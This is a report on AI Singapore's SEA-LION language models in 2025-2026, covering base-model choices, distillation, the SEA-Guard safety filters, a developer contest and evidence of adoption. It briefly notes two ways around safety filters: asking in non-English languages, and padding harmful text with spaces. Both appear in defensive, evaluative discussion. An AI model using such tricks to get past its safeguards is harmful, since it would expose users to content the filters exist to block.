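Indosat plans to build the next Sahabat-AI model on NVIDIA's Nemotron and to train it on chips in Indonesia. It announced the plan at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026. TelecomTV's *Working with NVIDIA's Nemotron, Indosat is bringing AI closer to communities* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which mentions neither GoTo nor AI Singapore. If Indosat starts directly from Nemotron, the new model will not descend from SEA-LION, although AI Singapore, which now uses Nemotron too, could still be involved.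 Indosat does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026.

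## Alibaba's Qwen and the widening choice of starting models, 2025 to 2026

AI Singapore had begun using models from more suppliers before Indosat turned to Nemotron. It built version 4 of SEA-LION on three starting models: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI project. Version 4.5 followed in May 2026, built on newer models from Alibaba and Google. The table lists the main releases, with dates from AI Singapore's model cards and staff.

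| Model | Date | Starting model | Main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4, 27B | August 2025 | Gemma 3 | 500 billion tokens, then post-training |
| Version 4, 32B | October 2025 | Qwen3 | 100 billion tokens, then 8 million question-and-answer pairs |
| Version 4, 8B (text and images) | December 2025 | Qwen3-VL | 9 million instruction pairs |
| Version 4, 8B | February 2026 | Apertus | 6.4 million instruction pairs |
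| Version 4.5, 27B | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | distillation from a larger Qwen model |
| Version 4.5, E2B | May 2026 | Gemma 4 | distillation from stronger models |

### What Google and Alibaba each did for version 4

Google helped with the training itself. According to Google DeepMind, AI Singapore trained the Gemma version on Google Cloud, where a customised copy of NVIDIA's NeMo software processed text 13 to 23% faster than Composer, the software used for Sahabat-AI. Google's engineers then nearly halved the time each training step took. The team also used Google's tools to generate test questions in Burmese and Khmer, where few existed. AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) lists 11 Google employees on the model's team.

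Alibaba's contribution is harder to measure. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), published on 24 November, credits Alibaba with the Qwen3-32B starting model and "technical support for advanced post-training". AI Singapore supplied the regional data, optimised the model and evaluated it. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so the partnership itself added only the technical support, and Alibaba does not say how much it provided. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, the card for a smaller Qwen version, lists no team member as an Alibaba employee.

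AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), is dated 16 October, so the 32-billion-parameter model was ready weeks before the announcement. The team continued pre-training Qwen3 on about 100 billion tokens from a collection of over a trillion in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They then post-trained it on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs. The card also lists Khmer and Lao as supported languages, but neither is in that collection, so the model's ability in them probably comes mostly from Qwen3.

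Alibaba Cloud advertised that the model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, which is true only of a compressed version. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB. The 8-bit version would fill all 32 GB, leaving no room for anything else, but the 4-bit version takes up only about 16 GB. Compression can make answers worse. AI Singapore measured a loss of under 0.5% for the 4-bit Gemma version, but its Qwen model card doesn't include a similar figure.

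The announcement also presents a change of tokenizer as an upgrade, and Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* adds that the new one handles Thai and Burmese script better. The new tokenizer is Qwen3's default. Neither source gives the number of tokens it needs for a Thai or Burmese word, which is the figure needed to check the claim. One drawback of the Qwen version is its shorter native context window, about 32,000 tokens compared with the Gemma version's 128,000.

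### First place on SEA-HELM

Alibaba Cloud reported that the new model ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with under 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore runs that benchmark itself, but a more important limitation is that Alibaba Cloud gives no score and AI Singapore's model card refers readers to the leaderboard instead.

Neither gives the margin over plain Qwen3-32B, which a company choosing between the two models would most want to know. If the margin is small, Alibaba deserves most of the credit for the first place, and the company could just use Qwen3. Ng and colleagues did publish this comparison for the small version 3 models, where regional training added 14 to 20 points. I expect a smaller gain on Qwen3, because Alibaba had already trained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages.

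The ranking also dates from November 2025, and AI Singapore has since replaced the model. Even then, the best model overall was not necessarily the best for a given country. According to slides by AI Singapore (2025), the overall score gives equal weight to each language, and to each skill within a language. A large gain in Burmese can therefore make up for a weak result in Filipino. Google DeepMind ranks the Gemma version fourth of 55 models overall but first for Tamil and Filipino, so a bank in Manila might have done better with that version.

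### Whether Singapore "dropped" Meta

Several outlets reported the release as a defeat for Meta. TechNode wrote that AI Singapore had moved SEA-LION off Meta's models and onto Qwen, and Global Times made the same claim in the headline of *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Global Times article relies on a statement from Alibaba, which cited media reports. Yicai Global (2025) attributes the comparison with Llama to the South China Morning Post. These articles may all go back to one or two reports, so their number is poor evidence for the claim.

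The claim is partly right. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, the full list of version 4 models, includes models built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus but none on Meta's Llama, which AI Singapore had used for versions 2 and 3. But Alibaba did not take Meta's place, since the Gemma version came first, in August 2025, and AI Singapore kept updating it after the Qwen version appeared. A more accurate headline would have said that Singapore was using Alibaba's models alongside Google's.

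AI Singapore also kept its ties to Meta's technology. In early 2026 Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, still listed Llama among SEA-LION's four foundations in an interview with GovInsider, presumably because the older models remain available. *Meta boosts AI innovation in Singapore with Llama Demo Day*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), names AI Singapore as a partner in a Meta programme for start-ups and public agencies. Even so, in July 2026 *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) still described SEA-LION as having swapped Llama for Qwen.

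### The case for several suppliers, and the worries

Pereira calls the use of several starting models a "multi-architectural strategy" and told GovInsider that AI Singapore would expand it. IMDA argues that this approach lets SEA-LION keep building on the best open models available, inherit their strengths and add what they lack in regional languages. On this view, AI Singapore's lasting assets are its text collections, question-and-answer pairs and tests, which it can reuse whenever a better starting model comes out.

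Qwen 2.5 scored about 11 points below Gemma 2 in tests by Ng and colleagues, yet a Qwen-based SEA-LION led its class within the year. A team committed to one supplier would have missed that improvement. Singapore's government does not expect SEA-LION to match the largest models. Four days after Alibaba's announcement, Tan told the SEA-LION Summit that it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" but a base model grounded in the region.

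Using several starting models means the team has to repeat some of its work, because each model has its own tokenizer, software quirks and licence. The team also cannot average the weights of a Gemma model with those of a Qwen model, because their parameters do not correspond.

A wider choice of suppliers helps with only some of the worries about foreign models. One worry is political. Computer Weekly describes the earlier versions of SEA-LION as an attempt at "sovereign capability", so that the region's data would not be just a minor part of the training data for American models. Global Times presents the Qwen release as an expansion of China's open-source AI, and Ho calls Singapore one of the first battlegrounds between American and Chinese AI companies. Using models from both countries makes it harder for either to claim SEA-LION as its own, though Pereira did not give this as a reason.

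A supplier could also stop publishing open models or tighten its licence. AI Singapore would keep the weights it had already downloaded, and with several suppliers it could build the next version on another supplier's model. This seems to me the best argument for the strategy.

A third worry is what the models contain, and having more suppliers does much less to address it. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) chose not to build their safety filter on Google's or Alibaba's existing filters because the policies behind those "are opaque and may introduce unknown biases". They used general-purpose models from the same two companies instead, but the training of those models is not very transparent either. AI Singapore's Qwen model cards describe tests of language, cultural knowledge, toxicity and chat. None of these tests would show whether a model favours Beijing's position on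 issues such as the South China Sea, which presumably matters to several ASEAN governments.

Apertus is the one starting model that addresses this worry. It comes from neither the United States nor China, and Swiss AI published its weights and also its training data, which AI Singapore had found lacking in Llama 2. AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) reports that the organisation released its version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also published its own post-training data and evaluation code.

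Few developers seem to have chosen the Apertus model for that reason. AI Singapore's list shows 296 downloads of it in a month of 2026, and about 2,900 of the Qwen model of the same size, which also handles images. Swiss AI has since released a successor, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, but AI Singapore does not appear to have built on it. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore* lists five models in version 5 from November 2026, three built on Qwen, one on Nemotron and one on Gemma. That site is an aggregator with obvious errors, such as dating the first SEA-LION models to 2024, so its details need confirmation.

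Alibaba also competes with SEA-LION through its own regional model, SeaLLM. Ng and colleagues had compared SeaLLM's third generation with SEA-LION version 3. Alibaba may gain more from supplying SEA-LION than from beating it, since Alibaba sells cloud services to the same businesses. GoTo, for example, has moved half its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, according to Computer Weekly.

### Version 4.5: learning from a larger model

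AI Singapore released version 4.5 on 20 May 2026. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced models built on both Qwen3.6-27B and Google's small Gemma 4 E2B. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a different method from the one used for the large version 4 models, with only distillation and merging and no continued pre-training.

In continued pre-training, the target is the token that comes next in the text. If an Indonesian sentence begins "I ate" and the next word is *nasi* (rice), training raises the probability the model gives to *nasi* and lowers that of every other token, including sensible ones such as the word for noodles.

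In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. The teacher might give rice 50%, noodles 20% and bread 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A common way to train the student is to minimise the sum, over all tokens, of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Because the student learns about many possible words at each position in the text, it can learn from far less text.

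The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The student learned to imitate it on SEA-Instruct-2602, an instruction dataset supplied by AI Singapore. The team then merged models, as it had for version 3. The simplest way to merge two models, such as the newly trained one and the original, is to take a weighted average of each parameter. The model card does not include the details of this merge.

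The team had good reason to move away from raw text. While working on the Gemma version, they found that Gemma 3 had probably already seen the good public text in languages like Indonesian, and that new material helped more than repeating text the model had already seen, according to Google DeepMind. Sahabat-AI's Indonesian score also fell after more training on SEA-LION's own corpus, which fits this finding.

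Distillation increased the dependence on Alibaba. In version 4, AI Singapore trained its model on 100 billion tokens of regional text that it had collected. In version 4.5, Alibaba made both the student and teacher models, and the student will tend to copy the teacher's mistakes about Thai or Burmese as well as its knowledge. AI Singapore's dataset still determines which languages and subjects the student is trained on, but this is a smaller contribution than it made to version 4.

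It is hard to tell whether the method worked better, because the card again refers readers to the leaderboard for scores. The two versions' chat results would not be comparable anyway, because AI Singapore changed the model that both judged the answers and supplied the baseline answers. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for version 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for version 4.5.

### SEA-Guard

AI Singapore warns in its model cards for the Gemma and Qwen versions that the models have "not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to developers. In early 2026 it released SEA-Guard, a set of filters that do part of this work by classifying each request to a chatbot, or each answer from it, as safe or harmful. Pereira told GovInsider that people often get round the safety training of global models, which is mostly in English, by asking for something harmful in another language.

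Some harms are also specific to particular places. Tasawong and colleagues, from the Thai institute VISTEC, Google and AI Singapore, give the example of a request based on the assumption that all Indonesians are Muslim, which a leading filter let through. Most multilingual filters are trained on machine-translated English examples, which rarely contain such cases.

The researchers therefore generated their own examples. They specified a country, a cultural topic, a type of request and a level of harm, and had the Gemma version of SEA-LION write requests in the voice of a local person. Four models wrote the answers. A model then rated each example ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the researchers averaged the ratings. They labelled an example safe if its average was below 0.33, harmful if it was above 0.66, and "sensitive" if it was in between.

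There were 870,000 examples per language left after filtering out those that did not meet the specification or that a simple word-counting program could classify. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each and found that about 8% were both poorly written and poorly labelled, mostly in Burmese.

The team trained filters with 4 and 8 billion parameters from Qwen-based SEA-LION models and one with 12 billion from Gemma 3. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each filter catches harmful items without flagging harmless ones in culturally specific material in Southeast Asian languages.

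| Filter | "In-the-wild" requests | Content-generation requests | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| SEA-Guard 8B | 98.6 | 59.0 | 71.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 96.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 98.0 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 86.4 | 40.3 | not tested |

SEA-Guard does well on both requests and answers. Google's much larger filter nearly matches it on requests but falls 15 points behind on answers. Alibaba's filter matches the SEA-Guard model of the same size on answers but misses far more of the harder requests. SEA-Guard also makes many mistakes on those requests, scoring about 60. The lead author had also helped create the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

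On general safety tests, SEA-Guard 12B scored higher than Qwen3Guard 8B on requests, 96.3 to 94.7, and slightly lower on answers. It held up better when the researchers disguised harmful text with extra spaces, the only kind of attack they tried. SEA-Guard does not cover Khmer or Lao, for which the researchers had no benchmark. LLM Reference lists a second version from October 2026.

### Dell and the 2026 Google agreement

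PR Newswire's *AI Singapore Collaborates with Dell Technologies to Help Democratise Access to AI* (2026) describes bringing SEA-LION to Dell's AI PCs and to "edge" devices, which process data on the spot instead of in a distant data centre. CRN Asia's *AI Singapore and Dell Technologies collaborate to democratize AI access* reports that the two will test how SEA-LION runs on Dell machines and that Dell has no immediate plans to build it into them. Another 2026 announcement could suggest that SEA-LION had gained a new government deal with Google.

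The most concrete product is a voice transcriber that combines OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser with SEA-LION and works offline, according to BriefGlance's *SEA-LION Roars* (2026). That would suit a clinic or bank that cannot send recordings to the cloud. Dell laptops do not come with SEA-LION, though, so Dell's sales don't measure its use.

The Google agreement does not mention SEA-LION by name. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced it on 20 May, the day version 4.5 came out. The agreement deals mainly with health research, education, business and AI safety. AI Singapore appears once, in a list of public bodies that Google Cloud already works with. The item most relevant to SEA-LION is a project on multilingual safety tests by Google DeepMind, IMDA and the benchmarking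 group MLCommons, which could help people evaluate filters like SEA-Guard.

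## The developer challenge and the evidence of use across ASEAN, 2025 to 2026

Outside Indonesia, few organisations seem to have adopted SEA-LION by mid-2025. AI Singapore tried to attract more developers with a contest, the Pan-Southeast Asia AI Developer Challenge. AngelHack's *PAN SEA-AI Developer Challenge 2025* lists its dates as 4 August to 31 October 2025.

### The developer challenge

AngelHack, a company that runs hackathons for corporate clients, organised the contest. Its *PAN SEA-Lion Developer Challenge* lists three aims: help teams build applications in the region's languages, push those applications towards the market, and get more developers using SEA-LION. Each team chose one of four tracks (healthcare, finance, education or the public sector) and a local problem that SEA-LION might help solve. The teams then had four weeks of online workshops and mentoring. AWS and Google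 provided cloud credits, and NVIDIA and IMDA sent speakers.

An AI system judged the first round and a panel judged the second. The final pitches took place at SWITCH, an innovation conference in Singapore. AngelHack counts 796 registrations, 236 first-round entries and 40 finalists, while AI Singapore counts nearly 800 people in 235 teams. AI Singapore probably counted only the teams that submitted something, since it would be unusual for almost every team that signed up for an online contest to send in an entry.

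Five projects won prizes.

| Prize | Project | From | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | LENTERA | Indonesia | Brings AI and lessons to schools without internet, on a small local server |
| Finance | PetInsureX | Thailand | Sells pet insurance, with a multilingual assistant, automatic claims reading and fraud scoring |
| Healthcare | SIMIS | Singapore | Guides people through using medical devices, with the help of a camera |
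| Public sector | Archival AI | Singapore | Annotates heritage photographs, combining AI with historians |
| Most innovative | Zipo | Indonesia | Teaches through personalised conversation |

AI Singapore's announcement says the winners' work ranges from financial literacy for people without bank accounts to health advice in several dialects. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion powering AI tools for migrant workers, local businesses* repeats this. But the finance winner insures pets and the health winner helps people use medical devices, so the descriptions may refer to other finalists.

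LENTERA is the best example of why a small open model is useful, because a school with no internet connection needs a model that runs on site. AI Singapore puts the cost at under 5% of typical internet costs. It gives no user numbers for any of the five projects, and it is unclear whether any of them is still running. AngelHack writes that the contest produced developers who "have shipped something with it", but a contest entry is not evidence of a product with customers.

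AI Singapore does not seem to have held a second developer challenge in 2026. That spring, it co-hosted a youth contest with the ASEAN Foundation, Google.org and IMDA. AngelHack's *AI Ready ASEAN Youth Challenge 2026* describes the contest as an "ideathon" to promote AI literacy, open to beginners, and does not mention SEA-LION.

SEA-LION featured more heavily in a Singaporean student healthcare contest that ended on 22 April 2026. The contest drew 880 students in 181 teams, and most teams, including the top eight, used SEA-LION and its sister model MERaLiON, according to GovInsider's *Singapore tertiary students leverage local LLMs to build healthcare solutions*. The winners built a voice companion that checks on elderly heart patients every day. Another team used SEA-LION to write health reports from camera footage, voice recordings and questionnaires, and built a fallback partly because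 of occasional API instability.

The contest is weak evidence that developers prefer SEA-LION to other models. Its organisers included IMDA, which promotes both national models, and the National University of Singapore, which hosts AI Singapore. Alan Goh of Synapxe, the national health-technology agency and the third organiser, said the goal was to build skills "rather than future implementation".

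### The adopters named at the SEA-LION Summit

AI Singapore presented the winners of its developer challenge at the first SEA-LION Summit on 28 November 2025, where it also named five organisations as adopters. The table classifies these organisations by the latest evidence.

| Organisation | Use of SEA-LION | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good Bards, marketing software | A model that clients can select | In service, but with no user figures |
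| NCS, IT services | Legal translation and compliance | Pilot |
| UN Women, Talking Justice | Complaints from workers in Thailand | Pilot, with SEA-LION still to be integrated |
| AWARE, a Singaporean women's group | No specific product described | Announcement |
| National Institute of Education, Singapore | No specific product described | Announcement |

Publicity for SEA-LION overstates Talking Justice more than any other project. Talking Justice is a platform on which migrant workers could file complaints in their own language, from a phone or a community centre, and get referrals to legal or psychological help. In AI Singapore's announcement, Cate Sumner, a consultant for UN Women, describes what will happen "when the Talking Justice Proof of Concept moves to deployment" and says the platform "will integrate SEA-LION". Computer Weekly quotes her without that condition and reports that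 UN Women "is using the model". A few months later, GovInsider wrote that SEA-LION had enabled migrant workers in Thailand to resolve legal disputes.

The project may have moved quickly in between, but UN Women does not seem to have announced a launch. Sumner's account is also the most specific, so it is safest to call the project a pilot. If the platform launches, it would be a good test of SEA-LION, because workers with a grievance may speak Burmese or Khmer and have no lawyer to correct a bad translation.

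NCS described its own work more cautiously. In July 2025, its *Scaling Southeast Asia's AI advantage* said the company was "piloting" SEA-LION for translating documents and detecting changes in regulations, and "currently testing" it on multilingual legal documents. NCS was also working out when SEA-LION was worth its cost, and planned to use it selectively within a larger system. By November, AI Singapore said NCS was building platforms for clients with SEA-LION, but it named no client.

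Good Bards has the best claim to be using SEA-LION in a product. Its chief executive, Alan Ho, said the company had made SEA-LION an option in its marketing software. Clients can presumably choose other models too, and he did not say how many choose SEA-LION.

Some much bigger companies have joined a consortium that will explore uses for MERaLiON, which is easy to confuse with SEA-LION because the two share a budget. IMDA lists Grab, DBS Bank, Microsoft and NCS among the consortium's first members, but their membership is not evidence that they use SEA-LION.

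### Country by country

ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Pereira told GovInsider that AI Singapore works with local companies and governments on "offspring models" for the region's less-resourced languages. The known examples come from Indonesia and probably Thailand.

Indonesia has the strongest evidence of use, through GoTo and Sahabat-AI. GoTo put SEA-LION into its own AI system in early 2024, according to Malay Mail (2025), which cites The Straits Times. Its chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, said that training a model from scratch is "often prohibitively expensive". *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* (Yeo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GoTo released a model for Indonesian and four regional languages, free on Hugging Face and open to commercial use. The 70-billion-parameter Sahabat-AI model of 2025 covers the same number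 of languages, but it is unclear whether the new release is a version of that model or is based on SEA-LION at all.

Singapore has the most adopters on AI Singapore's list, including NCS, AWARE and the National Institute of Education. Most of the uses they have described are tests or plans.

SEA-LION's links to Thailand include UN Women's pilot and AI Singapore's partnership with SCB 10X, the technology investment arm of the banking group SCBX. AI Singapore's Hugging Face page also has a collection called WangchanLION v3. Wangchan is a series of Thai models from VISTEC, the institute that worked on SEA-Guard, so WangchanLION is probably a Thai derivative of SEA-LION, though the name alone doesn't show that a Thai company uses it.

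The links with the Philippines are mostly academic. Montalan, the AI Singapore researcher who announced version 4.5, gave a guest lecture on SEA-LION at De La Salle University in May 2025. In August he presented Batayan, a Filipino benchmark, at a conference in Vienna. AI Singapore planned to expand its partnerships in the Philippines in 2025 and 2026.

AI Singapore named no adopter from Malaysia, Vietnam or Brunei at the summit. Vietnam's absence is a little surprising, since Vietnamese made up half of the regional text in the first SEA-LION. In Malaysia, Computer Weekly reports that Ryt Bank uses its own language model to let customers make transactions in ordinary language. A Malay-speaking SEA-LION might have been a candidate for that kind of service.

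The summit's list also included no adopter from Myanmar, Cambodia or Laos, where local developers arguably have the fewest alternatives. Ng and colleagues covered Burmese, Khmer and Lao in version 3, but AI Singapore fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter version 4.5 on Burmese and six other languages, not Khmer or Lao. A Cambodian developer therefore probably gains little by choosing it over plain Qwen.

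Timor-Leste's official languages are Tetum and Portuguese, and SEA-LION's regional training covers neither. The summit's list had no adopter there either.

In March 2025 a column in The Manila Times (2025) called SEA-LION a significant step, but argued that a "truly collaborative" model reflecting the region's diversity had yet to emerge. The public evidence since then mostly supports that argument. Researchers in several countries have contributed data and tests, but only Indonesian companies have publicly built a large product on the model. Anyone can download the weights, so companies elsewhere may be using SEA-LION without the public or AI Singapore knowing.

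### What the download figures measure

In May 2025, Malay Mail reported about 235,000 downloads of SEA-LION. Thirteen months later, Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, and The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) both gave the figure as more than 200,000. A running total should not fall, so the newer figure is probably old or heavily rounded. It doesn't show how much SEA-LION's use grew over the year.

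The download counts on Hugging Face are more recent. Each covers the previous 30 days, according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. In August 2026 the 17 entries on AI Singapore's list of version 4 models had about 7,600 downloads in total. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen version accounted for more than a third of these, and the main 27- and 32-billion-parameter models for about 1,300 each. If that month was typical, version 4 alone would get around 90,000 downloads a year, which is another reason to doubt the June total.

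None of these figures measures the number of users. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a particular file, usually a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the count includes requests that only check the file's details without fetching it. A test server that makes such a request every time it restarts could add hundreds of downloads a month without serving any customers.

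Hugging Face's download count can also be far too low. A bank could download SEA-LION once, copy it to its own servers and answer a million customers, and Hugging Face would record one download. The count also excludes copies from other sites. For example, AI Singapore distributes version 3 through Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, as well. Sahabat-AI's downloads are counted separately.

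Hugging Face sells detailed access logs to large customers who want to count unique downloaders, according to its *Hub documentation*. AI Singapore does not appear to have published such a count, which would still miss private copies. The most useful figure would be the number of requests SEA-LION answers each month, but only the companies running the model could supply it.

### Competition from national, regional and frontier models

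SCB 10X is a rival as well as a partner, because it develops Typhoon, a family of Thai language models. SCB 10X's *Building Multilingual LLM for Southeast Asia* (December 2025) summarises a discussion between Tjhi of AI Singapore and Potsawee Manakul, a researcher at SCB 10X. It argues that local models should collaborate rather than compete, and that global models are better at reasoning and coding while regional ones supply cultural knowledge. This position suits two developers of regional models, but it is also a large concession, because reasoning and coding are probably much of what companies pay for.

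Leslie Teo of AI Singapore had earlier responded to the national models in GovInsider's *How ASEAN's first large language model will support businesses*, arguing that many businesses would want a multilingual model as well as one specialising in Thai or Vietnamese. That makes sense for a company with customers in five countries, but a Thai bank whose customers nearly all write in Thai has less reason to care how well its model handles Tamil.

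SEA-LION's closest regional competitors are SeaLLM, from Alibaba, and Sailor, a model family from the research lab of Sea Ltd, the Singaporean owner of the shopping platform Shopee. Ng and colleagues call the performance of both "less than ideal" in languages such as Thai or Tamil. They cite evaluations by SCB 10X and AI Singapore, both of which make competing models.

On 22 June 2026 Sea itself announced a partnership with OpenAI, an American frontier laboratory, to build OpenAI's technology more deeply into Shopee and Sea's other businesses, according to Xinhua's *Singapore-based Sea Ltd. expands AI partnership with OpenAI across Southeast Asia, Brazil* (2026). The two companies are also trying to attract the developers that AI Singapore wants. According to the press release in Alvinology's *Sea and OpenAI Launch First Regional Codex Hackathon Series in Asia Pacific* (2026), they planned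 a hackathon in Singapore on 6 June for more than 150 people, centred on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

Sea's deal with OpenAI seems a more serious warning for SEA-LION than Typhoon is. Sea sells to customers across Southeast Asia, has its own researchers working on the region's languages, and could run any open model it liked, but it still chose OpenAI. This suggests that regional language skills were not enough to decide the matter. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's models are better at Thai or Indonesian, because the partnership also covers software development and Brazil, where SEA-LION has little to offer.

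No independent comparison of SEA-LION with the leading models of 2026 seems to be available, though one would help to settle this. The closest is a safety exercise that IMDA published in February 2025. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the exercise tested SEA-LION alongside Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and Cohere for AI's Aya. It looked for bias and did not measure general ability in regional languages, and developers have long since replaced most of the models tested. IMDA also helps to run the programme that funds SEA-LION.

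AI Singapore distilled SEA-LION version 4.5 from a larger Alibaba model, which would have made little sense unless the team thought that model was already good at the region's languages. The strongest closed models are probably better still, at least in widely used languages such as Indonesian.

AI Singapore replies that SEA-LION was never meant to win that contest. Pereira describes it as a layer of regional knowledge on top of global models, and told GovInsider that it "is not going to be the one size that fits all". He expects it may end up as one part of a system that uses several models. Leslie Teo had argued earlier that a small model is cheaper and easier to use, and can fit a specific need.

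The word "layer" is a little misleading. SEA-LION is a modified copy of an open model, so a company cannot add it to a closed OpenAI model to improve that model's Thai. The company would have to run SEA-LION separately and decide which requests to send to it. The cost argument is sound, but it applies equally to an unmodified Gemma or Qwen of the same size, so the case for SEA-LION again depends on how much better it performs than the model it was built from.

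Singapore's government still sees a reason to fund SEA-LION. Baharudin reports that in June 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said most countries could not realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. She said they should instead be able to govern AI well and choose their technology partners. She cited SEA-LION as an example of shared infrastructure and said Singapore would invest more in such resources, including language models. Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027 and plans to make AI adoption by smaller businesses a priority.
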